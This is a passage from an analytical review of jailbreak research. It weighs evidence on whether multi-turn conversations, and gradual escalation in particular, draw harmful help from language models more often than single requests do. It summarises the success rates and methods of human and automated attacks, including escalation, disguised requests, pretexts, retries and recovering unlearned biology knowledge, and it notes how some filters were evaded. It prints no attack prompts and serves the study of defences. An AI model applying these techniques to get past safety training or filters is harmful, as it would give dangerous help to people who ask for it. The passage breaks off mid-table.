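The four figures come from tests with different goals, judges and budgets, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The large difference here is between one message and several turns. Replacing a program with a person makes little difference in either column, which suggests that the human attacker was not the decisive factor, at least for this defence.

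However, two of the entries are weak. The ready-made messages were not written for RR, and a person with half an hour to write a single message for this model would surely have done better than zero. The Crescendo figure covers only ten goals, with twenty runs planned for each. Twenty complete runs would give each goal a rate that is a multiple of 5%, but the rates for individual goals are not multiples of 5%, so some runs seem to be missing from the count.

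Crescendo's success also varied widely by goal. RR cut it from 55.6% to 7.1% on one goal and made almost no difference on another. Overall, Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of runs against ordinary Llama 3, and RR lowered that rate by only ten percentage points. At least one run succeeded for each of the ten goals, so this automated attack would have scored 100% on this short list under Scale AI's method, which requires only one success per goal.

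The number of tries is harder to compare. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* had shown that repetition alone can draw harmful help from some models, and the red-teamers could repeat themselves as often as time allowed. In the survey, one red-teamer comparing DERTA with other models wrote that they had not noticed the others responding to repeated requests, but weren't sure they had been as persistent with them. The automated attacks also had many tries, but even PAIR, which adapts to the model's replies, achieved only 5.4% of goals on RR. This is some evidence that retries with feedback aren't enough without a conversation, or at least that PAIR's retries aren't.

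*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper about attacks that adapt to a defence, explains why no simple adjustment would make human and automated attacks comparable. Automated attacks often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people do, but each attempt costs far less, so comparing the number of attempts needed for a first success is misleading. The paper also warns that many entries in open competitions come from inexperienced attackers, whose average results can make a defence look stronger than it is. Scale AI avoided this problem by using professionals, so its rates describe skilled people rather than typical users.

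The red-teamers took more than one turn in 91.62% of the successful HarmBench conversations, but that doesn't show they needed the extra turns. Nobody had asked them to try with only one message, and a person with 30 minutes in a chat window will naturally keep talking. Some of those turns may have been refusals, or follow-up questions that filled out an answer already harmful enough to count. The researchers suggest restricting people to a single turn, or condensing the conversations into single messages, as Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) later did in *One-Shot is Enough*.

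The researchers acknowledge most of this and caution against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red-teaming is superior. They add that people cost orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, so a comparison at equal spending might give different results. Some of their other cautions suggest that the human rates could be too low, because real attackers may have more than half an hour, can recruit help, and usually care about a few goals instead of 240.

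### How much of it was gradual escalation

Red-teamers labelled each successful conversation with its main tactic, chosen from a list Scale AI had built up over dozens of commercial projects. Only one of the seven categories, "hidden intention streamline", resembles gradual escalation. It covers a series of turns that seem harmless individually but add up to a harmful request, and the researchers compare it to Crescendo. The other six are direct requests, getting the model to repeat or expand on a harmful statement, planting specific input to get a specific output, disguising the harmful content, asking for a particular format, and wrapping the request in a fictional or urgent scenario.

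The paper shows the shares of these tactics only in a chart. In the text, Li and colleagues single out three tactics as effective against all four defences. One is the gradual tactic, but the other two are disguised content and direct requests.

The success of direct requests weakens this study as evidence for escalation. The defences refused nearly all plain requests in their developers' tests. Zou and colleagues report that such requests succeeded on 1.2% of goals against RR and none against CYGNET, and Sheshadri and colleagues report none against LAT. Yet professionals sometimes succeeded with direct requests, presumably because they worded them better or kept trying longer than benchmark tests do.

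Red-teamers could choose only one tactic label per conversation, even if they used several tactics, so a conversation labelled as a fictional scenario may well have escalated too. The share of conversations labelled as escalation therefore would not show how often escalation occurred, let alone whether it caused the attacks to succeed. Testing whether it did would require attempting the same goals with and without gradual escalation.

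### The unlearning test

The red-teamers also attacked a different kind of defence, machine unlearning, which tries to remove selected knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact, so that a jailbreak has nothing to bring out. The researchers applied an unlearning method called RMU to Llama 3 8B to remove hazardous knowledge of biology. They confirmed that the model's scores fell on multiple-choice questions about that subject but held up on general knowledge. They then made 43 of the biology questions open-ended and tried to get the model to answer them.

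The red-teamers had no technical training in biosecurity, and 30 minutes proved too short. The researchers therefore removed the time limit, let the red-teamers choose their questions, and stopped after 240 hours in total. That is more than five and a half hours per question, compared with a maximum of 90 minutes per goal in the main test. People graded every answer, because HarmBench's judging instructions don't suit this material.

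The red-teamers recovered answers to 11 more of the 43 questions than the six automated attacks combined, a lead of 25.6 percentage points. They beat the best single attack by 39.6 points. Successful attempts took 20.5 minutes on average, and 85.7% of them needed more than one turn. The researchers suspect that attackers with a background in the subject would have done better.

The test shows that the knowledge was still in the model and that the automated attacks failed to recover much of it. It is weaker evidence about conversations than the main test, because the red-teamers had far more time, chose what to work on, and had to overcome an apparent lack of knowledge rather than a refusal. The researchers warn against comparing the success rates of the two tests.

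### The dataset

Scale AI released the successful attacks as a dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), which contains 2,912 user messages in 537 conversations, or about five per conversation. Each conversation comes with its tactic label, the time it took and the red-teamer's notes. The researchers removed all the model's replies, along with many conversations on biological, chemical and computer security. Access requires an application and is limited to non-commercial research.

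The released conversations are not a representative sample of the attacks. The success rates imply 685 successes on the HarmBench goals alone, so Scale AI held back more than a fifth of the successful conversations, mostly on the subjects where help would be most dangerous. The set includes only successful attacks, all against variants of one small model, so it can't show whether escalating conversations fail less often than others.

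Some of the conversations seem to have only one turn. The printed example of a direct request contains one user message. The published figure of 91.62% equals 492 out of 537, and no whole number out of 685 gives it. If the figure describes the released set, about 45 of its conversations consist of a single message.

Other researchers have since used the dataset to test other models by sending the recorded messages in order. These messages can't adapt to the new model's replies, and Russinovich and colleagues had already seen Crescendo messages written for one model fail on harder tasks when sent to another. A low attack success rate on replayed MHJ conversations is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist a person who can adapt to its replies.

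## From late 2024: repeats with other methods and on current models

Conversations recorded in 2024 are weak evidence about newer models, so researchers have repeated the comparison with new attacks. Most of these repeats found that models gave harmful help more often over several turns than in response to a single message. The difference ranges from about three percentage points to more than 70, but in one large test three models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-message ones. The repeats also mix gradual escalation with other kinds of multi-turn attack.

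### More turns or more tries

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, July 2025) reported an automated attack that succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 86% of the time within five turns, compared with 35% in one turn.

Their program took another turn only if the previous one had failed, so the 86% reflects up to five tries. By Nguyen and colleagues' formula for independent tries, five tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once about 88% of the time. Tries at the same goal aren't independent, because some goals are harder than others, so plain repetition would probably have done somewhat worse. Even so, extra tries alone could produce a gap of about 51 points. Reddy and colleagues attribute the gap to gradual steering and defences that wear down over time, but they don't compare their five-turn conversations with five fresh single messages.

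### MultiBreak

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark, comes closer to a direct comparison because it uses the same harmful goals in single requests and in multi-turn conversations. It contains 10,389 conversations of two to six user messages each, covering 2,665 distinct goals. The user messages are scripted, so they don't adapt to the target model's replies.

For comparison, the researchers used a separate program, ADV-LLM, to write a one-message attack for each of the goals behind these conversations. The conversations succeeded more often than the single messages, and the difference grew with the number of turns. The largest gain was 44.8% (presumably percentage points, since the paper calculates its other gains that way), for six-turn conversations in the five categories of harm where single messages had done worst.

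Choosing those categories inflates the gain, because a category can have one of the lowest single-turn rates partly by chance. Its rate would then tend to rise in any second test, even another single-turn one.

The scripted conversations and single messages were also selected differently. Song and colleagues kept a conversation only if it had succeeded in at least three-quarters of its trials across several open models and automated judges, but they describe no such filter for the single messages. The conversations had therefore already worked on other models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, two families that also appear in the final test. The filter also complicates the finding that more turns work better. The researchers chose the lengths at random when they generated the scripts, but among the scripts that passed the filter, the goals at six turns may differ from those at two.

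A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix avoids some of this. The researchers took 50 goals unlike those in the benchmark and had their program write new conversations for those goals, apparently without discarding the failures. They then compared the conversations with the original one-message requests.

| Target model | One turn | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
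| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

The gains here are between 3 and 13 points. With 50 goals, a rate of 8% is four successes, so the smaller gains could easily be chance. On Llama, the longest conversations succeeded less often than the medium ones, which doesn't fit a steady effect of length. The comparison should also have favoured the conversations, because they were worded to get past refusals and most of the original requests were not. On the benchmark's own scripts, Llama 3.1 8B complied 63% or 68% of the time, depending on the judge. Some of the drop to 21% must come from the different goals, but the drop still suggests that the filter matters a great deal.

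Song and colleagues also tested two defences designed for conversations. One of them, NBF-LLM, reduced the scripts' success rate on GPT-4.1 mini from 71.0% to 19.4%. This is some evidence against Russinovich and Salem's pessimism about defences other than output filters, though a fixed script can't adapt when a defence blocks it.

### Cisco's test of open models

Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products, has published two larger comparisons. The first, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), used one of those products to test eight open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A language model judged the results.

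Chang and colleagues sent each of eight models 1,024 single prompts and also attacked it over several turns. On average, the single prompts succeeded 13.11% of the time and the multi-turn attacks 64.21%. The success rate was higher over several turns for every model, by 10.5 percentage points for Google's Gemma 3 1B and by 73.5 points for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but in their published rates it ranges from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Microsoft's Phi-4.

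They attribute much of the variation to the developers' priorities, with Google putting more effort into safety and Meta, Mistral and Alibaba more into capability. That may be right, but Google's Gemma was also by far the smallest of the eight models. A model with one billion parameters may sometimes fail to produce harmful help because it can't do the task.

The paper also breaks down the multi-turn results by strategy. One of the five strategies, incremental escalation, which Chang and colleagues group with Crescendo, had an average success rate of about 64% across the eight models. The other four averaged between 62% and 66%, so escalation was highly successful but no more so than the other multi-turn strategies.

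Chang and colleagues acknowledge that repeating a single prompt could raise its success rate, so a user who kept retrying one-message attacks would do better than 13%.

### Cisco's test of closed models

In May 2026, Conley and Chang's *Proprietary Problems* extended the comparison to 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each model, or 30,090 in all, and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

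The table covers nine of the models. The last column is a rough baseline for comparison that does not come from the study. It gives the chance that at least one of five independent tries would succeed if each were as likely to work as one of the single prompts.

| Target model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Difference (points) | Five independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 | 63% |
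| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 | 13% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 | 10% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 | 88% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 | 99% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 | 99% |

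Eight of the 15 models had a gap of more than 15 points in one direction or the other. The seven with smaller gaps were two small versions of GPT-5.4 and all five Claude models. Opus 4.5 had the smallest gap of the Claude models. Against the Claude models, 2% to 4% of single prompts succeeded, compared with 11% to 16% of multi-turn attacks.

The models' ranking changed considerably between single prompts and multi-turn attacks. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was the fourth most vulnerable model to single prompts and the least vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. GPT-5.4 looked about as safe as the Claude models on single prompts, but over several turns it complied with harmful requests more often than any of them. Anyone choosing a model for a chat service by its single-turn rate could therefore pick one that is more vulnerable over a conversation.

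Small differences in rank mean little. The usual 95% margin for a rate p measured on n attacks is

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

which comes to about 3 points for a rate near 12% and the 466 or so attacks that each model faced. Six of the models had multi-turn rates between 11% and 14%, so the test can't put them in order.

### Whether Cisco's two arms match

The measurement that Conley and Chang call paired is paired by model. They don't state that the single-prompt and multi-turn tests used the same harmful goals, and the categories they report suggest that the goals differed. They highlight hate speech, profanity and specialised advice for single prompts, and murder, the extraction of hidden prompts and the exploitation of forests for multi-turn attacks.

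In the single-turn arm, the researchers drew prompts from a bank of adversarial messages instead of asking outright, so the study compares two kinds of attack. They had chosen some of the messages because they often work.

Attacks on all three Nova models succeeded less often over several turns than with a single prompt. Extra turns alone can't lower an attacker's success rate, so the multi-turn attacks must differ from the single-prompt ones in more than length.

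The multi-turn attacker also gets more chances to succeed. A single prompt gets one reply, but a multi-turn attacker can adapt after each reply, and Conley and Chang give no limit on the number of turns or retries. In three of the rows above, the multi-turn rate is within two points of what five independent tries would give. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro are 10 to 12 points above that rate, and the other four rows are far below it. Real retries would succeed less often than independent ones, so this comparison doesn't show that retries explain the gaps, but it does make a ninefold increase like GPT-5.4's less striking.

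It is also uncertain what the multi-turn rate counts. The rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, with about 4.8 attacks per conversation. The share of conversations with at least one success would normally be higher. Conley and Chang took the verdicts from Cisco's existing test records without rechecking them, and they don't say how many of those verdicts a person had reviewed.

Gradual escalation had the lowest success rate of the five strategies in this test, at 20.04% pooled over all 15 models, while the highest rate was 29.89%. In both Cisco studies, attacks over several turns usually succeeded more often than single prompts, but escalation had no special advantage over the other multi-turn strategies. As with Scale AI's tactic labels, though, a conversation labeled as another strategy may also have escalated.

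The study's cleanest comparison is between Grok 4.1 Fast with and without its reasoning step. Turning reasoning on reduced the model's multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47% and its single-turn rate from 34.15% to 23.98%. The gap between the two rates shrank from 54 points to 19, so its size can vary with settings even for one model.

Cisco has a commercial interest in finding large gaps between single-turn and multi-turn results. The disclaimer in its open-weight paper says the findings are meant to highlight, among other things, the value of professional AI security solutions. That is a reason to want an independent repeat, though Cisco did publish the Nova results, which don't help it sell security products. Conley and Chang also cite Singhania and colleagues, who found models 71% more vulnerable after five turns than in single-turn tests.

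### Five-turn rates on models from 2026

*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, October 2026) tests more recent models. It mainly measures how much of a successful conversation an attacker needs to replay, but it also reports how often two automated attacks, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, succeed within five turns. In both attacks, language models plan a conversation and adapt it to the replies. The test used 159 HarmBench goals. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as success.

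| Target model | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.9% | 11.3% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 15.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 8.2% |

The top two models are older than the other four, which did clearly better under X-Teaming. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the newest, gave harmful help with nearly half the goals. All six models gave harmful help at least some of the time under both attacks.

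These rates can't show whether a conversation draws more harmful help than a single request, because the test didn't also make the requests in a single turn. Under X-Teaming, GPT-5.6 Luna gave harmful help with 13.8% of the goals. The conversation adds about 9 points if Luna would help with 5% when asked outright, but only about 2 if it would help with 12%. The number of goals also leaves a margin of about 5 points either way around the 13.8%.

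The rates may instead be low because the attacker in every case was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. A more capable attacker might well have succeeded more often. A larger budget would also have raised the rates. When Wei and colleagues continued the failed X-Teaming conversations for up to five more turns, the rate rose to 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 54.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### What developers report

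Developers run their own multi-turn tests before releasing a model. Anthropic reports single-turn and multi-turn tests of harmful requests separately in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models.

In the card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), Anthropic says the model's multi-turn behaviour is in line with that of Claude Opus 4.8, but that its replies tend to be too long and detailed in some situations where the aim is to limit harm. On a new multi-turn test about elections, Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline replies than its predecessor. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports overall results comparable to Sonnet 4.6's, but says the newer model tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation.

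These statements compare a model with an earlier one. They can show that the newer model is no worse than the older one in multi-turn conversations, but not how much more often it gives harmful help in a conversation than in response to a single request. Anthropic also updates its multi-turn tests to keep pace with attackers, which helps find current weaknesses but makes a long-term trend harder to establish.

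Anthropic also found that the safety instructions it adds on its chat site improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Cisco tested closed models without such instructions or any outside filters. Its rates therefore describe the models businesses get through the developer interface, and chat sites may be more resistant to harmful requests.

A developer's single-turn results can give a false impression of agreement with outside tests. Chang and colleagues regard their results for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b as roughly consistent with OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, in which the model refused between 96.0% and 98.2% of the time. The implied failure rate of 1.8% to 4.0% is fairly close to Cisco's single-turn success rate of 6.35%, but far below the multi-turn rate of 39.66%.

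### Why rates from different papers cannot be ranked

Putting all these numbers in one list would not reliably show which model is safest or whether models are improving. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, is an open model with fixed parameters, so it should behave in much the same way whoever tests it. Chang and colleagues report a multi-turn success rate of 87.02% for it, and Reddy and colleagues report 86%. Wei and colleagues report 80.5% with one attack and 32.7% with the other. If these figures had come from four different models, the one at 32.7% would have looked far safer than the rest.

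Which model is more vulnerable can also depend on the attack. X-Teaming succeeded more often against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash than against Muse Glimmer, but ActorBreaker succeeded slightly more often against Muse Glimmer. The ActorBreaker difference is small enough to be due to chance, as are many of the differences that papers use to rank models.

The choice of judge can have an even larger effect. Song and colleagues replayed four older sets of conversations on GPT-5 and had two automated judges assess the replies. For CoSafe, one of the four sets, the rate of harmful help was 0.6% with Llama Guard as the judge and 51.9% with GPT-4o mini. For Scale AI's human-written conversations, the rates were 8.7% and 42.2%. The human-written conversations were therefore more than ten times as effective as CoSafe by Llama Guard's ratings, but less effective by GPT-4o mini's.

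Trusting the more accurate judge doesn't solve the problem, because which judge is more accurate can depend on the model being tested. When people checked a sample of verdicts on MultiBreak, they agreed with the GPT judge on 91.3% of replies from GPT-4.1 mini but only 13.4% of those from the small DeepSeek model. They agreed with Llama Guard on 79.2% and 77.2%, respectively. A comparison between two models can therefore be wrong even when the same judge scores both, as in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues.

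The papers also differ in what they count as success. Wei and colleagues require the highest score on a five-point scale. Cisco counts any reply that breaks the model's safety rules, including one that reveals hidden instructions. Song and colleagues report success rates for one, five and ten tries. With the same scripts and judge, the rate on GPT-4.1 mini rises from 74.8% with one try to 88.4% with ten.

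Ulurmak and Kurban calculated no combined effect in their survey of 373 studies because the studies used incompatible measures. They avoided comparing numbers across papers whose procedures differed enough to change what was being estimated, and they did not treat a high success rate as stronger evidence when the budget or the judge was unclear.

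## From March 2025: is it the escalation, or the extra text and extra tries?

A conversation that builds up to a harmful request differs from an outright request in at least four ways, and most comparisons so far changed several of them at once. The requests progress from mild to harmful. The model has more text in its context by the time it receives the harmful request. The attacker has had more tries. The messages also tend to contain wording or a pretext that the outright request lacks, and that content might have worked just as well in a single message.

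These explanations lead to different predictions. If the order matters, the same messages should work less well in another order. If the amount of text matters, other text of the same length should work equally well. If the number of tries matters, the outright request should work equally well once the attacker can repeat it as often. If the content matters, it should still work when sent all at once. Researchers have tested versions of all four predictions, but none of the studies below tested all four on the same models and goals.

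### What retries alone could do

If a model gives harmful help on 10% of independent tries, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

Ten tries could therefore raise an attacker's success rate from 10% to at most 65% without any escalation. The gain could also be zero. If one goal in ten always worked and the other nine never did, the average would still be 10%, and ten tries would achieve no more goals than one. The figure for a real model lies somewhere between 10% and 65%, so testers have to measure it.

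A success rate of zero on the first try also doesn't show that repeated tries would fail, as Nguyen and colleagues found by repeating requests to Llama 2 7B. They used the default randomness setting of the software that ran the model, so unusually erratic wording in its replies doesn't explain their result. If all 50 of their requests had the same chance of success, a 0.7% chance per try would be enough for half of them to succeed at least once in 100 tries. A tester who tried each request once would then see no successes about 71% of the time.

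The kind of try also matters, because an earlier refusal stays in the model's context if the attacker asks again in the same conversation, but not in a new one. An escalating conversation gives the attacker up to one try per turn, but each turn makes a different request, so an equal number of turns is not simply an equal number of tries.

### The same text in one message or several

Song and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the turns, because that requires keeping the wording the same as well as the goals.

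Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, disguised the harmful words in AdvBench goals and sent almost the same text either as one message or in pieces over several turns. They labelled the results of 382 such tests by hand, on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The attack succeeded 21.0% of the time as a single message and 24.1% over several turns.

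The three-point difference is small, but Gibbs and colleagues emphasise that the two formats often succeeded with different attacks. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% worked only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked over several turns also worked as a single message, but some worked only as a single message.

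They ran each version only once, however, so some of this mismatch must be chance. Suppose the format made no difference and every run succeeded with the same probability p. The share of successful attacks that worked in only one format would then be

2(1 − p) / (2 − p),

which is about 88% for p = 22%. Real attacks differ in strength, which would bring the figure down, but running the same format twice would have shown how far. The figures for Claude 3 Opus are also what five and one out of twelve attacks would give. If those were the counts, six tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that chance could affect the size of the differences, but doubt that it explains all of them.

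Some models also had trouble understanding the text when it came in pieces. GPT-4 understood 77.1% of the single messages but only 58.6% of the multi-turn versions. Among attacks that the models understood, the average success rates were 28.7% for single messages and 36.1% for several turns, so the gap more than doubled. Several turns could therefore weaken refusals once a model can follow them, though the two rates no longer cover the same attacks. Either way, this is evidence about the number of turns, not about gradual escalation, because the pieces of a disguised request don't build up from mild to harmful.

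The format had a larger effect on separate safety filters. NeMo Guardrails, a filter that asks a language model (here GPT-4) to check each input, missed 51.8% of the single-message attacks but none of the multi-turn ones. This may be partly because the researchers counted a conversation as blocked if the filter flagged any message in it, which gave the filter more tries too. The filter also wrongly flagged 96.1% of harmless multi-turn conversations written in the same disguise.

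### Human conversations as single prompts

In March 2025, Ha and colleagues applied the same idea to the 537 conversations in Scale AI's human dataset. They replayed each conversation on four models and rewrote it as a single prompt in three formats. A GPT-4o judge scored the replies with the StrongREJECT guide.

| Target model | Replayed conversation | Single prompt, lowest to highest of the three formats | Best of the three formats for each conversation |
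|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |

Six of the twelve single-prompt rates are higher than the conversation rate, and six are lower. The abstract reports a lead of up to 17.5 points for single prompts, but this comes from the last column, where single prompts get three tries and the conversation gets one. Ha and colleagues list this best-case measure among their limitations.

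The result also depends on the score a reply needs to count as a success. If only the maximum score counts, just two of the twelve single-prompt rates are higher than the conversation's. On GPT-4o mini, the conversations reached the maximum 31.7% of the time, and the single prompts between 15.6% and 22.9%. The conversations seem to have drawn more complete help from this model, even though the replayed messages could not adapt to its replies.

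The claim that single prompts get past filters more easily also holds only when the attacker can pick the best of three versions. Llama Guard passed 66.1% of the original conversations as safe, but only 56.6% to 58.5% of the single-prompt versions. Picking the best of the three raised the single-prompt figure to 71.0%.

Ha and colleagues did refute the idea that an attacker always needs a live exchange. The models they tested often gave harmful help when the whole build-up came in a single prompt, with no earlier replies that the models might try to stay consistent with. This goes further than the work of Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose pasted conversations still contained the model's replies.

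However, Ha and colleagues never sent the outright request, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have worked. Their single prompts contain everything the person wrote over several turns, in the original order. A model that helped in both the conversation and the condensed version could still refuse the outright request. The experiment does suggest that a developer can't solve the problem by watching only for long conversations.

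### The last message with and without the history

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, had GPT-5 write 1,500 five-message scripts, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. They sent the last message of each script to seven models, once after the other four messages and once by itself.

| Target model | Illegal activities, without history | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, without history | Offensive content, with history |
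|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This design rules out two of the rival explanations quite well. Repeated attempts at the harmful request can't explain the difference because the script had no retries, and the content of the last message can't explain it because it was the same in both conditions. On illegal activities, the earlier messages still added 12 to 33 points for four of the five GPT models.

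The results for offensive content are less clear. The GPT models complied with most of these last messages even without the history, and adding it lowered the rate by 8 points for GPT-4o and 11 for GPT-5 Mini. With 500 scripts, chance would seldom produce differences that large, so the earlier messages probably made these two models more cautious. GPT-5 Mini's average across the two subjects rose by less than one point because its 10.6-point fall on offensive content nearly cancelled a 12.5-point rise on the other subject.

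The judge was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which agreed with people on 98.0% of the replies in a validation sample. A few errors could noticeably change the rates near zero, but not a rise from 0.7% to 33.5%.

Even so, the comparison doesn't isolate escalation. The history adds text as well as a build-up, and Kumarappan and Mujoo did not test a history of four unrelated messages of the same length. In one printed example, the last message also includes a professional pretext, so some of the rates "without history" are for requests that were already disguised. They had also refined their script templates to make the attack effective, so the results don't show how often a typical build-up would work.

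Kumarappan and Mujoo propose a defence in which the safety system rechecks the last message without the rest of the conversation. On their scripts, this could at best bring GPT-4o mini's rate on illegal activities back to 0.7%, but it would not prevent most of the offensive content. It would also do little against a conversation whose last message only implies the request, as in the example that Russinovich and colleagues analysed.

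### Persistence against escalation

In August 2026, Li and colleagues published the most direct test of whether repeated asking is enough to draw harmful help. They tested four models on the 100 harmful goals of JailbreakBench, another public list, under three conditions. In the direct condition, the attacking program stated the goal outright. In the persistence control, it repeated the request with slight rewording after each refusal, up to ten times, without escalating. In the third condition, it used FITD, a gradual escalation attack named after the foot-in-the-door effect, with a budget of ten turns.

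GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5, and a single score of 4 or higher counted as success. The last column, which is not from the study, shows the overall success rate that ten fresh, independent tries would have if each succeeded at the direct rate.

| Target model | Direct | Persistence | Escalation | Ten independent tries at the direct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 98% |
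| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | nearly 100% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 40% |

Persistence, or asking again in the same conversation, added only 2 to 6 points to the direct rate for these models, whereas the rate under escalation was 35 to 59 points higher than under persistence. With 100 goals, the margin of error on each rate is at most about 10 points, so the gaps between escalation and persistence are far too large to be chance. The small effect of persistence is good evidence against the simplest version of the idea that more turns mean more harmful help.

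But the persistence control keeps earlier refusals in the conversation, which may make the model more likely to refuse again. The control is therefore a better measure of what a persistent user can get in one conversation than of what a user can get by repeatedly opening new ones. This difference matters because escalation beats the figure for independent tries (last column) only on Llama-3.3-70B, and the four-point gap there could easily be chance.

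Ten real tries would fall short of that column, perhaps by a lot. Ten tries with the scripts of Song and colleagues raised the rate on GPT-4.1 mini by only about 14 points, although independent tries would have raised it to nearly 100%. If outright requests behave the same way, GPT-4o would refuse many of the goals all ten times, and its rate would stay well below 71%. That seems more likely than not, but it is a guess. To settle it, a study would need to compare one ten-turn escalation with ten fresh conversations that each state the goal outright, using the same judge for both.

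The escalating conversations probably also contained somewhat more text than the persistence conversations by the time the harmful request arrived, because refusals tend to be short and helpful answers long. Li and colleagues describe the two kinds of conversation as comparable in length, which is true of the number of turns.

### Rising, repeated and random order

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues addressed the amount of text, using a different attack and seven older open models. Before asking for one of 50 AdvBench goals, the program asked a series of questions from a collection in which each is rated for how malicious it is. The ratings rose from question to question in one condition, stayed low in another, and varied in no particular order in the third. All three conditions had the same number of turns.

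| Target model | Rising order | Low level repeated | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

The Llama-3 results best support escalation, because rising order had a success rate more than 30 points higher than either alternative. If only the amount of text mattered, the three success rates should have been about the same.

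Li and colleagues write that rising order was strongest on every model, but on three of them it tied with another condition. Repeating low-level questions did just as well on both Vicuna models, and random order did just as well on Mistral. Several of the other leads are small. Each of the 50 goals is worth two percentage points, so rising order beat random order by only three goals on both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2. Only Llama-3 has a clear lead over both alternatives. When a model reaches 96% to 100% in more than one condition, there is also little room for a difference to appear, whatever the true effect.

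The results for the Vicuna models suggest that a mild lead-in was enough and that the gradual rise added nothing. Random order did badly on both, perhaps because a more malicious question early drew a refusal that stayed in the conversation. If so, that condition measures the effect of an early refusal as well as the benefit of a good order.

Across the seven models, the average success rates were 89% for rising order, 77% for repeated low-level questions and 60% for random order. Most of the success therefore remained when the questions before the final request did not escalate. It is unclear how much the success depended on those questions at all, because the experiment had no condition in which the program made the final request without them. It also had no condition with unrelated text, such as gardening chat, which would test the simplest version of the length explanation. The repeated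 low-level questions come closest to that.

Li and colleagues conclude cautiously that the advantage they observed in the two experiments is consistent with a contribution from how the attacker organises the conversation, beyond the amount of context. The data fit that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that requests have to escalate step by step for a conversation to work.

### Equal budgets and stricter judges

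The 71% for escalation on GPT-4o also depends on the judge, and there is some reason to think a stricter one would give a lower figure. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran FITD and four other multi-turn attacks under common conditions, with 159 HarmBench goals and four target models. They first gave each attack the settings from its original paper, with up to 50 messages to the target model per goal. They then limited all five attacks to ten messages, with at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. Finally, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed.

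The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Attack | Original settings, attack's own judge | Ten messages, attack's own judge | Ten messages, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
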